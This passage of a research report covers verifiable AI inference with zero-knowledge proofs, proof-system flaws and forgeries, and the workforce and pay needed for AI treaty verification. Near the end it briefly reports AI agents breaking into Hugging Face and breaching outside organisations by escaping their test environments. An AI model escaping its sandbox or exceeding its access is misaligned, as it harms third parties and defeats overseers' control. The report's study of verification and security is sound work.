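In 2024, zkLLM proved a run of a 13-billion-parameter model on 2,048 tokens in a little over 13 minutes. Two systems from 2026, MoonMath.ai's Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve, are much faster. Anthropic built FlashProve with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the blockchain company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). FlashProve proves runs of "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token.

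| System | Model | Chip | Tokens proved | Proving time | Proof size | Proving overhead | Hides weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Nvidia A100 | 2,048 | 803 s | Under 200 kB | Not given | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 135 MiB | 50 | No |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 | 16,384 | 398 s | 346 MiB | 41 | No |
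| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, about 17 billion used per token | Nvidia H100 | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 s | 19 MB per request | 72–94 | Yes |

The zkLLM times and the FlashProve batch time come from Solberg's comparison, and the zkLLM proof size comes from Xia and colleagues. Preparing the commitment takes extra time, but the prover can reuse it. With FlashProve, preparation takes about 39 minutes per model, and the prover can then use the commitment for roughly 16 million requests.

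Proving overhead is the work of producing a proof divided by the work of running the computation it proves, so it depends on the baseline researchers choose for running the computation. Solberg's baseline is a purpose-built program that runs the whole-number model. Against standard serving software, Sable's overhead for 4,096 tokens is about 90, close to FlashProve's. Per parameter and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM, but it runs on a newer chip and does not hide the weights.

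The startup Attestable claims to prove 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. It calls its benchmarks alpha results, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, and has not published its code.

An overhead of 500,000 times was one reason Baker and colleagues left zero-knowledge proofs out of their layers. The best overheads are now below 100 times. Their other objection, that the proofs expose the model's architecture, still applies to FlashProve, as Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) points out.

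Text length is now a bigger obstacle than model size to proving inference at frontier scale. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, far fewer than many real conversations contain. Sable handles 16,384 but ran out of memory at 32,000, partly because the work of comparing each token with all the earlier ones grows with the square of the length.

A provider must also switch an existing service to the whole-number model before it can add proofs. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that researchers checked 192 replies from ordinary software against FlashProve's whole-number model, and none matched the model's preferred token at every position. Solberg found that the whole-number version of Qwen2.5 preferred the same next token as the original 86 per cent of the time. On MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, it scored 81.8 per cent, compared with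 83.2 for the original.

Proving every reply would take 70 to 90 times as much computing as producing the replies. A provider could instead record all its replies and let the verifier choose which ones to have proved. Proving one in a thousand would add less than 10 per cent to the provider's computing. Re-running the sampled replies would take far less computing than proving them, but it needs a machine that both sides trust with the weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a workshop on AI verification, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically feasible with current methods. That seems right for short texts and occasional checks.

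### Why is training so much harder?

Each training step runs the model on some data, works backwards through the network to find how each weight should change, and updates the weights. The proof must cover all of this, and each step depends on the one before. Training is also often randomized, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes, so the prover must show that it did not choose the random numbers to suit itself.

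Early systems worked only on small networks. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) reports that one of them, zkDL, could prove a forward and backward pass through a network of 10 million parameters in tens of seconds. Kaizen, from 2024, took about 15 minutes to prove each training step of an image-recognition network.

Recent work mostly concerns low-rank fine-tuning, in which the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Xia and colleagues report that, on an A100, the VeriLoRA system takes two to four minutes to prove one such training step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the prover allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total for a single step, and one chip can handle this only because it processes the layers one at a time.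 *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports a faster system that takes 17 to 31 seconds per step. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take 47 to 87 hours to prove.

Even a 1,000-fold overhead would make it impractical to prove a frontier training run. If the run used 10,000 chips for three months, the same chips would need 250 years to prove it. The true figure is probably higher, because full training changes every weight at every step and the prover would have to commit to the new values each time.

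*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by having the developer prove a model's test score instead. The developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses the test data, so the developer cannot train for the test. For a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens, the main operations took 131 seconds to prove, though this was a test of components rather than of a complete proof. Such a proof could support a claim about what a model can or cannot do, but it would not help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, because the score does not show how much computing went into the model.

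### Four kinds of expertise in one design

A cryptographer who understands sumcheck perfectly may still be unable to build a fast zkML system, because numerical methods, programming for graphics processors (which include most AI chips) and security review all affect the same design decisions.

Solberg traced about a third of Sable's loss of accuracy to two sets of numbers, the "queries" and "keys", that the model stores with only 8 bits each. Using 12 bits instead would make the scores computed from them far too large for the lookup table of exponentials. Every score would then need another rounding step with its own proof, and Solberg estimates that proving would take 30 per cent longer for 4,096 tokens and 68 per cent longer for 16,384. Whoever chooses the number of bits has to foresee these consequences, which an engineer who knew only numerical methods would miss.

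The programming is difficult because the prover has to commit to about 600 billion intermediate values for a text of 16,384 tokens. These do not fit in memory, so Sable processes the model layer by layer and recomputes values it cannot store. Recording the commands for one layer and replaying them for the others cut the time for a 4,096-token proof from 133 to 106 seconds. Other sensible ideas reduced performance. For example, spreading one calculation over more threads increased its running time from 41 to 53 milliseconds.

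Some shortcuts save time but weaken security. When a lookup combines several values into one number, designers commonly use powers of a single random number as the weights. Solberg proved that this shortcut reduces security by up to 2.6 bits for the largest entries in Sable, and used a separate random number for each value instead. A programmer without training in proof theory would probably not notice the difference, because the program works either way.

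People in neighbouring fields usually lack some of the skills needed. Machine-learning systems engineers understand chips and rounding, but they are used to treating small errors as harmless, and a prover may exploit those errors. Many of the people who build fast provers work for blockchain companies, and competitions such as ZPrize have rewarded them for speeding up individual operations. Xia and colleagues reviewed 20 hardware designs for faster proofs and found that only three had been tested on machine learning, all with an older type of image-recognition network.

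A team can divide the work, as FlashProve's did, although *Sable* has only one named author. AI can also do part of it. According to Enter.co's *FlashProve*, Anthropic credits its model Claude with FlashProve's improvements.

### What does a mistake look like?

A mistake in a proof system may go unnoticed because honest proofs still pass. Such a mistake shows only when someone constructs a proof of a false statement and the verifier accepts it, as with the missing check on the remainder.

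Similar faults turn up in professional software. *AI meets Cryptography 2* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) describes one in a library for OpenVM, a system for proving that an ordinary program ran correctly. The library accepted a number from the prover without checking that it belonged to the required subset of the field, so a dishonest prover could pass off any false equation of a type common in cryptography. The developers have since fixed it. *SP1 6.8.1 Closes a Rust Verifier Flaw That Could Pass Invalid Proofs* (EconoTimes, October 2026) reports a fault in a similar system, SP1, whose verifier could approve an invalid computation because the stated dimensions of some data did not match the data.

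Neither system is specific to neural networks, but zkML offers the same opportunities for forgery and some of its own. Solberg tried a forgery that exploited wrap-around in finite-field arithmetic to change every token a small model generated. Sable rejects the forgery, but would have accepted it if the bound in one equation had been slightly looser.

To find such faults, a reviewer has to think like a dishonest prover and know the mathematics well enough to forge a proof. Sable's automated tests corrupt every message in a proof, one at a time, and confirm that the verifier rejects the result. This shows that the existing checks work, but it may not reveal a missing one. An AI auditor found the OpenVM fault and wrote a short demonstration of it. Human specialists then confirmed that an attacker could exploit it and worked out which projects it affected.

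Formal verification can rule out some mistakes. The FlashProve team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound. But the team warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match, so somebody still has to compare them by hand. The proofs also do not cover the prover or the fast verifier meant for everyday use. A fault in the prover cannot make a sound verifier accept a false claim, but it could leak the weights. Succinct, the company behind SP1, used Claude to check the main theorems from thirty pages of new cryptographic arguments in Lean before the arguments had been peer reviewed. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal considers this strong evidence, but no substitute for a thorough review by other cryptographers.

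Each side of a treaty would need its own reviewers for the proof system, as it would for chip testing. A government that found a flaw in the system would have good reason to keep it secret, and the other side might never find out, because a forged proof passes the same checks as a genuine one.

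## How many people can do this work?

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says that barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification, "by some optimistic measures". It doesn't explain whom the figure covers or how they were counted. Someone who builds network taps full-time would presumably count, but it is unclear whether a cryptographer with one paper on proofs of inference or a policy researcher who designs inspection schemes would.

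The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, initiated a two-day workshop in Berkeley in 2026 that about 40 people attended. That count leaves out specialists who were not invited or could not travel, and it includes some people without a technical background. The participants came from companies, think tanks, universities and nonprofits, or worked independently. They spent one session on where to find more people.

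A larger workshop in San Francisco in May 2026 drew more than 100 researchers and engineers, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. But the organisers, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, held it alongside a major computer security conference, so security researchers already in town could attend out of curiosity. They also aimed it at research funders and AI policy experts, according to the event page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026).

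These figures are compatible, because fifty people could work mainly on verification while another fifty or more follow it closely. But none of the figures separates chip security designers and cryptographers from everyone else.

The San Francisco talks give a rough idea of how people divide between specialities. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes contributions by eleven named people. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented methods of detecting tampering, Quintus Kilbourn of the blockchain company Flashbots discussed open hardware and supply-chain security, and Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois spoke about zero-knowledge proofs. The other eight covered subjects such as confidential computing, recomputation, power measurements and formal verification. If the 50 people in the Institute for Progress's count were split the same way, only about 14 would specialise in securing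 hardware or in zero-knowledge proofs. Eleven hand-picked contributors are a poor sample, so the true number could easily be half or double that.

### How large are the teams?

Few teams publish their size. Amodo describes its own pilot and Lucid Computing's test site without saying how many people work on either. In May 2026 both companies were hiring researchers and engineers to build prototypes, and so was RAND, an American research organisation that advises governments. The best remaining evidence of how many people do this work is the names on papers and workshop programmes.

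For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), a proposal for network taps, has five authors. The taps would compute a hash of everything entering or leaving a data centre, so that an auditor could later demand the matching data. In a research note on the same subject, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya appeals urgently for people with backgrounds in networking, hardware, security or business.

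| Team | Work on verification | Published size, or people named |
|---|---|---|
| Amodo | Recomputation pilot, network taps, power analysis, memory wipes | No figure given |
| Lucid Computing | Test site for attacks on verification equipment | No figure given |
| RAND | Secure logging, power measurements, checks on chip memory | Three people named at the San Francisco workshop |
| Cankaya and colleagues | Network taps | Five authors |
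| University of Illinois | Zero-knowledge proofs of inference | One speaker |
| University of Birmingham and Zeroth Research | Zero-knowledge proofs of other facts about a model | One speaker |
| MoonMath.ai | The Sable proof system | One named author |

Author lists are an imperfect guide to how many people do this work, because they leave out technicians and may include people who helped for only a few weeks. Adding up the lists across the field would also count some people several times. Gabriel Kulp, for example, appeared on the San Francisco programme as a RAND researcher and led a discussion there with MATS, a research training programme, as his affiliation. He also co-wrote two of the main studies of verification, by Baker and colleagues and by O'Gara and colleagues.

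The table omits engineers at chipmakers, who may be the largest group with similar skills. Nvidia's confidential computing staff build attestation for chips already in data centres, but a count of AI verification researchers probably excludes them. Tim Fist says in the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties. This is How We Get Them* that Nvidia designs about 90 per cent of the world's AI chips. TSMC manufactures about 90 per cent of those, and big American cloud companies use around 70 per cent.

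Fist sees this concentration as an advantage, because a government would have to persuade only a few companies to change their designs. It helps less with hiring, because most engineers who know the internal design of a leading AI chip probably work for one company, and they can't take its confidential designs to a nonprofit.

Governments cannot fill the gap from their own staff either. Fist and colleagues write that the US government lacks technical expertise in verification and would need to get it by working with AI companies, chip designers and cloud firms.

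Skilled engineers also need hardware to test their designs on. A current AI server may sell for hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack for more than $3 million, and Fist and colleagues call access to such hardware a major bottleneck. Skilled engineers outside large companies may therefore have no way to test their designs.

### From the adjacent pool to the people available

The adjacent pool consists of people who have most of the needed skills but work on something other than AI verification. Official statistics are little help in counting them because the US government counts computer hardware engineers and information security analysts but has no separate category for secure chip designers or cryptographers.

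Attendance at CHES, the main academic conference on cryptographic hardware, gives a starting point for estimating the number of hardware security engineers. CHES typically draws a few hundred people, but most engineers who work on secure products never go, because their employers have little reason to publish. If 400 people attend, and they make up 4% to 10% of those who design, program or attack secure chips for a living, the pool is 4,000 to 10,000 people worldwide.

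The number of people who can work on zero-knowledge proofs is harder to estimate. The general conferences of the International Association for Cryptologic Research each attract several hundred people, but they cover all of cryptography. Many of the people who build proof systems work for blockchain companies and may never submit a paper. An estimate of 1,000 to 4,000 people is little better than a guess.

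Most of these people could contribute to a verification project, but far fewer have all the skills needed to lead one. Caliptra's records may give a rough idea of the share who do. In the 2024 snapshot, ten people had proposed changes to its hardware code, equal to about 2 per cent of the project's 571 listed contributors. The two counts come from different sources and dates, and many of the 571 were probably not specialists, so the share among specialists may well be higher. The estimate below uses 2 per cent, with a range of 1 to 5 per cent.

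For zero-knowledge proofs, 2 per cent of 2,000 people is 40. As a rough check, Xia and colleagues measured six zkML provers. If each had a separate team of five to ten authors, 30 to 60 people have built such a system, though probably not all of them could lead work on another.

The last step is to estimate availability, the share of potential leaders who already work on AI verification or would move to it within about two years. Some would not want to move, and others could not afford the pay cut or have signed non-compete agreements. The low assumption is that 2 per cent are available, mostly people who are already worried about AI. The high assumption is 30 per cent, with governments funding the work at industry rates and persuading chipmakers to lend their staff.

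| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware security specialists | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 |
| Zero-knowledge proof specialists | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Share able to lead verification work | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| People able to lead | 50 | 160 | 700 |
| Share available within two years | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Leaders available | 1 | 16 | 210 |

The extremes are unlikely, since every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction. The middle figure of 16 is close to the 14 specialists estimated from the San Francisco talks, but both numbers are so rough that their closeness is little evidence that either is right.

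The estimate depends most on availability. With the other assumptions kept at their middle values, varying availability moves the estimate between 3 and 48, compared with 8 to 40 for the share able to lead and 10 to 28 for the size of the two pools. This is partly because there is so little evidence about availability, but also because it depends on decisions that governments and employers could change within months. Gaining experience of making secure chips takes years, but an engineer who already has it and works on phones could switch as soon as she got an acceptable offer.

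Petrie and Aarne's estimates for FlexHEG come to 42 to 92 person-years, or 14 to 31 people working for three years. One such project could use up all 16 leaders in the middle estimate if everyone on it had to be capable of leading the work, but a chip team normally has a few senior designers and a larger number of engineers who build and test the parts. If each leader could direct four people from the adjacent pools, 16 leaders could support 80 posts, including their own. That would be enough for two or three projects the size of FlexHEG, provided the leaders had the right mix of skills. In the middle estimate, 12 of the 16 would be hardware specialists and only four would be cryptographers, so a scheme that depended on large zero-knowledge proofs would run short of people first.

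Counting other occupations would raise the estimate. Network taps have to process traffic at very high speed, and engineers who build hardware for high-frequency traders already know how to do that. The estimate also leaves out machine-learning systems engineers. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development. The signatories have shown an interest, and some of them probably tune large clusters for a living, though they may not be able to detect hidden training.

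### Each side needs its own experts

Most of the people in these counts are in the United States. Of the eleven speakers on the San Francisco event page, nine had American affiliations, one was at the University of Birmingham in Britain, and one was at the University of Waterloo in Canada. None worked at a Chinese institution. The event's location exaggerates the American share, since researchers who worked nearby could attend more easily.

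Participants at the Berkeley workshop discussed when and how to involve Chinese researchers. They found a small but growing AI safety community in mainland China, but essentially no one working on verification for treaties. Chinese AI companies mostly do not express serious concern about AI risks in public, and the participants could not tell how much this reflected the companies' real views and how much it reflected caution.

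China does have companies that design AI chips and universities with large cryptography groups. In the terms of the estimate above, it probably has a substantial adjacent pool, though almost nobody in it is currently available for this work. If the Chinese government decided that verification mattered, it could make people in that pool available faster than it could train chip designers from scratch.

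Each government would need its own experts, because neither could rely on the other's. Fist describes a precedent from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which an X-ray scanner measured missiles as they left a Soviet factory by rail. The scanner had to show a missile's diameter without revealing the rest of its design, and Soviet officials would have been very unlikely to accept an American engineer's assurance that it did. A network tap in a Chinese data centre would be harder to check, because a malicious circuit in the tap could be far smaller than anything an inspector would notice on an X-ray machine. China would need its own people to examine the design and the finished devices, and the United States would need an equally capable team to check that China had not found a way to cheat.

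Both sides could start together. Fist and colleagues acknowledge that American government involvement might make foreign governments trust the technology less, and that ideally several governments would help develop it or at least observe its development. But they consider it more important to set up a programme quickly than to get international support first. That may save time at first but cause delays later. If Chinese engineers saw the equipment only when it was finished, they would have to learn how it worked and test it before their government could sign anything, and testing a tamper-resistant enclosure is slow even for experienced engineers.

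Specialists from other countries could help, and Fist and colleagues suggest that countries with national AI institutes build technical capacity for verification together. A British or Canadian laboratory might seem neutral to an American official but would probably seem less so to a Chinese one, because British and Canadian intelligence agencies cooperate closely with American ones.

Immigration and export rules further restrict who can hire foreign specialists and what those specialists can work on. The United States limits most new skilled-worker visas for companies to 85,000 a year, and applications regularly exceed the limit. Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt, so they may be able to hire a foreign cryptographer when a startup cannot. Export law may still restrict her work after she arrives. If an American company shows controlled technology to a foreign national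 who is not a permanent resident, the law treats this as an export to her home country, and the company may need a licence. A Chinese engineer in California could therefore be free to work on an open root of trust but need a licence to work on the AI chip that will contain it.

Security clearances restrict the people who know most about how states attack hardware. The US government normally grants clearances only to citizens, so a classified project excludes foreign specialists and competes with open work for American ones. Fist and colleagues want intelligence agencies to develop their own ways of monitoring foreign AI computing, alongside a public programme that would share its methods with other countries. A specialist in attacking hardware could be useful to either, but in the classified job she may be unable to publish what she finds and will have to report her foreign contacts. China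 would also have good reason to refuse her as an inspector.

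## What do chipmakers, cloud firms and AI laboratories pay hardware security engineers?

An engineer who secures phones or servers would probably earn less working on AI verification. Several American states, including California and New York, require employers to publish a salary range in job adverts, so large companies' salaries are fairly easy to find. The adverts rarely give the value of the company shares that engineers usually also receive, which for a senior engineer may be worth as much as the salary.

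### What do the adverts offer?

Much of the work that companies advertise is close to what a verification project needs. Nvidia's *Senior Security Architect* (2026) is a job leading the design of the root of trust in the company's chips. Its *Senior Hardware Security Architect, GPU* is for a less experienced engineer, who would look for weaknesses in the designs of its graphics processors. Microsoft's *Principal Security Engineer* (2026) is a job writing the software that securely starts and attests a data-processing chip in its cloud. Apple's *SoC Security Engineer* (2026) covers security features in both chips and software, and Google's *Senior Software Engineer, Hardware Security* covers isolated environments for running sensitive code. AMD makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, but its *Senior SoC Security Architect* (2025) is for a different product line.

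The AI laboratories want many of the same skills. OpenAI now designs its own AI chips, and its *Systems Software Engineer, Security, First Party Hardware* role makes one engineer responsible for secure boot, attestation, firmware signing and rollback protection, from early design until the machines leave service. Anthropic's *Platform Hardware Security* role involves similar work on the servers that train its models. Its *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) role is for someone to look for weaknesses in these systems, preferably with experience of physically disturbing chips to make them fail.

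| Employer | Post | Base salary | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD | Chip security architect (2025) | $128,400–$192,600 | $160,500 |
| Google | Isolated environments for sensitive code | $174,000–$252,000 | $213,000 |
| Apple | Chip security engineer | $181,100–$272,100 | $226,600 |
| Nvidia | Graphics processor security, level 4 | $184,000–$287,500 | $235,750 |
| Microsoft | Secure boot and attestation, Bay Area or New York | $188,000–$304,200 | $246,100 |
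| Nvidia | Root-of-trust architect, level 5 | $224,000–$356,500 | $290,250 |
| OpenAI | Security of its own AI hardware | $230,000–$385,000 | $307,500 |
| Anthropic | Attacks on hardware and firmware | $320,000–$405,000 | $362,500 |
| Anthropic | Firmware and attestation | $405,000 | $405,000 |

The laboratories pay more than chipmakers, but the gap depends on the level at which a chipmaker would hire the same person. OpenAI asks for at least seven years' experience and Anthropic prefers eight. Nvidia also asks for eight years from its root-of-trust architect, whom it might hire at level 4 or 5. The midpoint of OpenAI's range is 30 per cent above Nvidia's pay at level 4 and 6 per cent above its pay at level 5. Anthropic's $405,000 is 72 per cent above level 4 and 40 per cent above level 5.

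Nvidia's salaries for its most senior engineers overlap with the laboratories'. Its *Senior Software Engineer, Attestation Services* posting goes up to $431,250 at level 6, and its 2025 *Senior Security Engineer, Purple Team* posting offered up to $425,500 and required at least twelve years' experience. OpenAI's ranges are still the highest. Its *Hardware Security Engineer, Trusted Computing and Cryptography* posting, now closed, goes up to $465,000, and a job board's summary lists ten years' experience as a requirement. Its 2025 *Offensive Security Engineer, Hardware* posting goes up to $490,000.

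Pay also varies widely within one company. In 2025, Google offered a starting salary of $132,000 for its *Silicon Security Engineer* role and up to $320,000 for the person leading the security design of its Tensor chips. Apple's *Firmware Security Researcher, SEAR* (2026) starts at $129,300. Apple's *Build and Compute Systems Security Reviewer, SEAR* (2026), which pays $150,400 to $277,600, may be a better comparison for verification because the job includes reviewing Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing private AI requests on its servers.

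AMD's low figure may be misleading, since it is a year older than most of the others and is for a job that doesn't involve AI chips. AMD's *GPU Hardware Security Architect*, a 2026 advert for work on its AI and graphics chips, gives no salary and rules out visa sponsorship. Anthropic sponsors visas, but warns that it cannot do so for every role or candidate.

### Comparing offers for one engineer

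Suppose an engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area has eight years' experience of secure boot and attestation. A chipmaker offers her the midpoint of Nvidia's level 4 salary range, and an AI laboratory offers the midpoint of OpenAI's. The adverts omit the value of the shares, so this comparison assumes yearly grants worth 50% of her salary at the chipmaker and 100% at the laboratory.

She is also considering three employers that cannot give her shares. A verification nonprofit offers an assumed $200,000. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models, offers close to the limit on most federal salaries, a little under $200,000. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000, with a midpoint of about $140,000 at $1.33 to the pound.

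| Offer | Salary | Shares per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | $308,000 | $308,000 | $616,000 |
| Chipmaker | $236,000 | $118,000 | $354,000 |
| Verification nonprofit | $200,000 | None | $200,000 |
| CAISI | $197,000 | None | $197,000 |
| UK AI Security Institute | $140,000 | None | $140,000 |

These totals leave out bonuses, taxes, health insurance and pensions. Public pensions can be generous, so the government offers are somewhat better than they look. Living costs in London also differ from those in California.

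The engineer would give up $154,000 a year by choosing the nonprofit over the chipmaker, about three quarters of it in shares. If the chipmaker gave no shares, the difference would be only $36,000, which a nonprofit could cover with a modest pay rise. If the shares were worth as much as her salary, the difference would be $272,000. A nonprofit that checks only the salaries in job adverts will therefore badly underestimate how much it needs to offer. The laboratory's offer is worth $416,000 a year more than the nonprofit's, and no plausible error in the assumptions would close that gap.

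With benefits and payroll taxes, the chipmaker's offer roughly matches the $400,000 per specialist assumed earlier. At the laboratory's rate, the 42 to 92 person-years that Petrie and Aarne estimate for FlexHEG would cost $26–57 million before benefits, rather than $17–37 million. A government could afford that, but it would have to route the money through an organisation that can pay such salaries.

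### Why is it hard for governments and universities to compete?

The US government has special hiring authorities for experts, some with higher pay limits, but hiring through even the faster ones routinely takes three to six months. A Top Secret clearance can take more than a year. An AI laboratory can often make the same person an offer within weeks.

Conflict-of-interest rules make the move more expensive for anyone who owns shares. A federal employee generally cannot work on matters that affect a company in which she has a financial interest. An Nvidia engineer who joined CAISI to work on AI chips might first have to sell her Nvidia shares and give up any she has not yet received. She could also face restrictions on her work after leaving government. People might accept this for a permanent career change, but few would for a one-year appointment.

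Federal agencies can avoid some of the pay problem by borrowing staff. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, universities and eligible nonprofits can lend people to agencies and share the cost. The Act excludes for-profit companies, so CAISI could borrow a professor of chip security but not an engineer from Nvidia. The government can appoint company staff as temporary experts or consultants, but these appointees may not do the work of regular employees.

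Universities usually pay less than governments at the start of a career. A postdoctoral researcher in the United States typically earns under $100,000, less than half the salary of a level 4 engineer at Nvidia. Professors earn more, can consult for companies and are free to choose their research, so universities may find it easier to keep established researchers than to hire experienced engineers from industry.

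Nonprofits such as RAND have more freedom than government agencies to set salaries and hire quickly. But a donor may see a $350,000 salary as extravagant even when a chipmaker would pay the same person more.

### What else keeps engineers in industry?

Engineers at large companies usually receive the shares they are granted on joining in instalments over about four years, and lose the remainder if they leave early. Suppose the engineer in the example joined the chipmaker two years ago with a grant then worth $472,000, or $118,000 a year. She has received half the shares, and the other half was worth $236,000 at the original price. If the share price has since doubled, she would lose $472,000 by leaving now. An AI laboratory can offer her new shares to replace them, but a nonprofit would have to pay her in cash.

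Shares also encourage people to stay at the laboratories, though with more risk. Nvidia shares trade on the stock market, but employees of a private company can usually sell theirs only when the company allows it. An engineer whose wealth is mostly in such shares may want to stay until she can sell them.

Chipmakers can also offer access to designs that outsiders never see. Nvidia lets its security engineers examine "current and upcoming designs" and run tests on a model of the chip before it is manufactured. AMD wants its architect to research protections for future chips and help engineers debug the first samples. A researcher at a nonprofit can buy a finished chip and attack it, but may spend months working out details that an Nvidia engineer could look up in an afternoon.

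When engineers leave, their confidentiality agreements stop them from taking this knowledge with them. California does not enforce most noncompete agreements, but engineers there must still protect a former employer's trade secrets. An engineer who joined a verification project could use her general understanding of how secure boot fails, but not an unpublished weakness in her old employer's boot code, even if the project needed that exact information. The project would also have to show that its open design contained none of her old employer's secrets, which is hard if she wrote both that design and her employer's.

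The career risk of leaving industry depends on the kind of work. A designer who spends three years on a prototype that nobody manufactures may find it harder to return, because employers want evidence of finished products. OpenAI, for example, looks for experience in shipping or securing real hardware. Attack specialists may benefit from time outside industry. Anthropic's preferred qualifications for its offensive security post include at least five first-author talks at leading security conferences. An engineer who attacks open verification equipment and publishes the results could build such a record faster than one whose employer keeps every finding secret.

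A well-funded verification project could reduce several of these obstacles, for instance by hiring on five-year contracts and persuading a chipmaker to give the project's engineers access to its designs under an agreement that both governments accept. Higher salaries alone would do little for designers who need access to upcoming chip designs.

### Does the mission attract people?

Some specialists do accept lower pay. The few dozen people already working on verification include researchers and engineers who could probably earn more at a chipmaker or an AI company. We can infer little from their choice about the thousands of people in the adjacent pool, most of whom have probably never heard of the work. The letter that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed in July 2026 shows wider sympathy, but signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up half one's income.

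The laboratories also use their missions to recruit. Anthropic says its purpose is to make AI safe and beneficial. It asks applicants why they want to work there and says it values the answer highly. Someone worried about dangerous AI could reasonably decide that protecting a leading model from theft is more useful than building a prototype for a treaty that may never exist. Nonprofits therefore have to make the case for verification specifically, because applicants persuaded only of the importance of AI safety may join a laboratory instead.

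Anthropic also offers to match some employees' donations of shares. An engineer on the example's laboratory terms could donate half of her shares each year, worth $154,000, and cover about three quarters of a nonprofit salary before any matching. She may do more good by staying and donating if verification projects mainly lack money, but her donation would help much less than her own work if they have money and cannot find anyone who can design a tamper-resistant enclosure.

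### How did demand change after the summer of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in misconfigured tests. In August, Anthropic announced that it was moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. In one year they would do about 150 person-years of work, more than Petrie and Aarne estimate the whole of FlexHEG would need.

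The transfer probably did not take many hardware specialists away from verification, since product engineers seldom design roots of trust. The incidents mainly involved AI agents escaping the environments where companies were testing them, so the immediate remedy is better isolation, monitoring and network security. But the transferred engineers will need experienced people to direct them, and a company rebuilding its security will be less willing to lend its few firmware experts to an outside project.

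Anthropic first advertised for an offensive hardware engineer on 10 July, the day before the attack on Hugging Face began. An Anthropic advert from August lists experience with Caliptra, the open root of trust, as an advantage. Probably only a few dozen people could lead the design of such a chip component, and a verification project would want the same people.

Posted salaries show little sign of a sudden rise. In January 2026, Anthropic was offering $300,000 to $405,000 for low-level system security. By August, its range for a platform security post was $320,000 to $405,000, though the higher minimum may only reflect a different job. But companies can raise pay through larger share grants, which the adverts do not show. Better evidence would be how long each post stays empty or how many qualified people turn down an offer.

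### Do forecasts of a chip workforce gap help?

In 2023, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, and the consultancy Oxford Economics projected that the US chip industry would add about 115,000 jobs by 2030. They estimated that about 67,000 of those jobs could go unfilled if the number of people completing relevant courses did not rise. Technicians, most of whom do not need a four-year degree, made up 39 per cent of the projected gap.

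Much of that gap is in jobs unrelated to security. A country could train thousands of technicians to run chip factories without gaining anyone who could design a root of trust. The rough estimate given earlier was that 120 hardware security specialists worldwide could lead verification work. Doubling that number would take another 120 people, less than 0.2 per cent of the forecast gap. Even an error of tens of thousands of jobs in the forecast would not be evidence of whether those people exist.

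Official American projections are also too broad. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment of information security analysts to grow by 29 per cent between 2024 and 2034, and employment of computer hardware engineers by 7 per cent, but most people in both categories do work other than hardware security.

The general forecasts still help in judging how hard employers will compete for engineers. If chipmakers cannot find enough ordinary designers, they will pay more to keep the ones they have, including those who could learn security. More graduates would ease that competition and, after some years of practice, more of them could become security specialists.

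## Does the blockchain industry take cryptographers away or train them?

A different set of employers competes for cryptographers, mainly companies that write software for blockchains. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, such as payments, that thousands of computers each keep and check for themselves.

Short proofs can replace most of this repeated checking. Suppose 10,000 computers each run the same 1,000 transactions, and each transaction takes one unit of work. Together they do 10 million units. If one company instead runs the transactions and proves the result, with 1,000 times the work of running them alone, it does 1 million units. If each computer then needs 5 units to check the proof, checking adds 50,000, and the total falls by almost 90 per cent. StarkWare, an Israeli company, used this method to build Starknet, a network that processes transactions outside the Ethereum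 blockchain and records the results on it.

The same calculation makes proofs a poor choice for AI, where a single verifier would do better to re-run the model unless the weights are secret. Blockchain companies therefore had a commercial reason to hire proof engineers long before AI companies did.

### What do blockchain companies pay?

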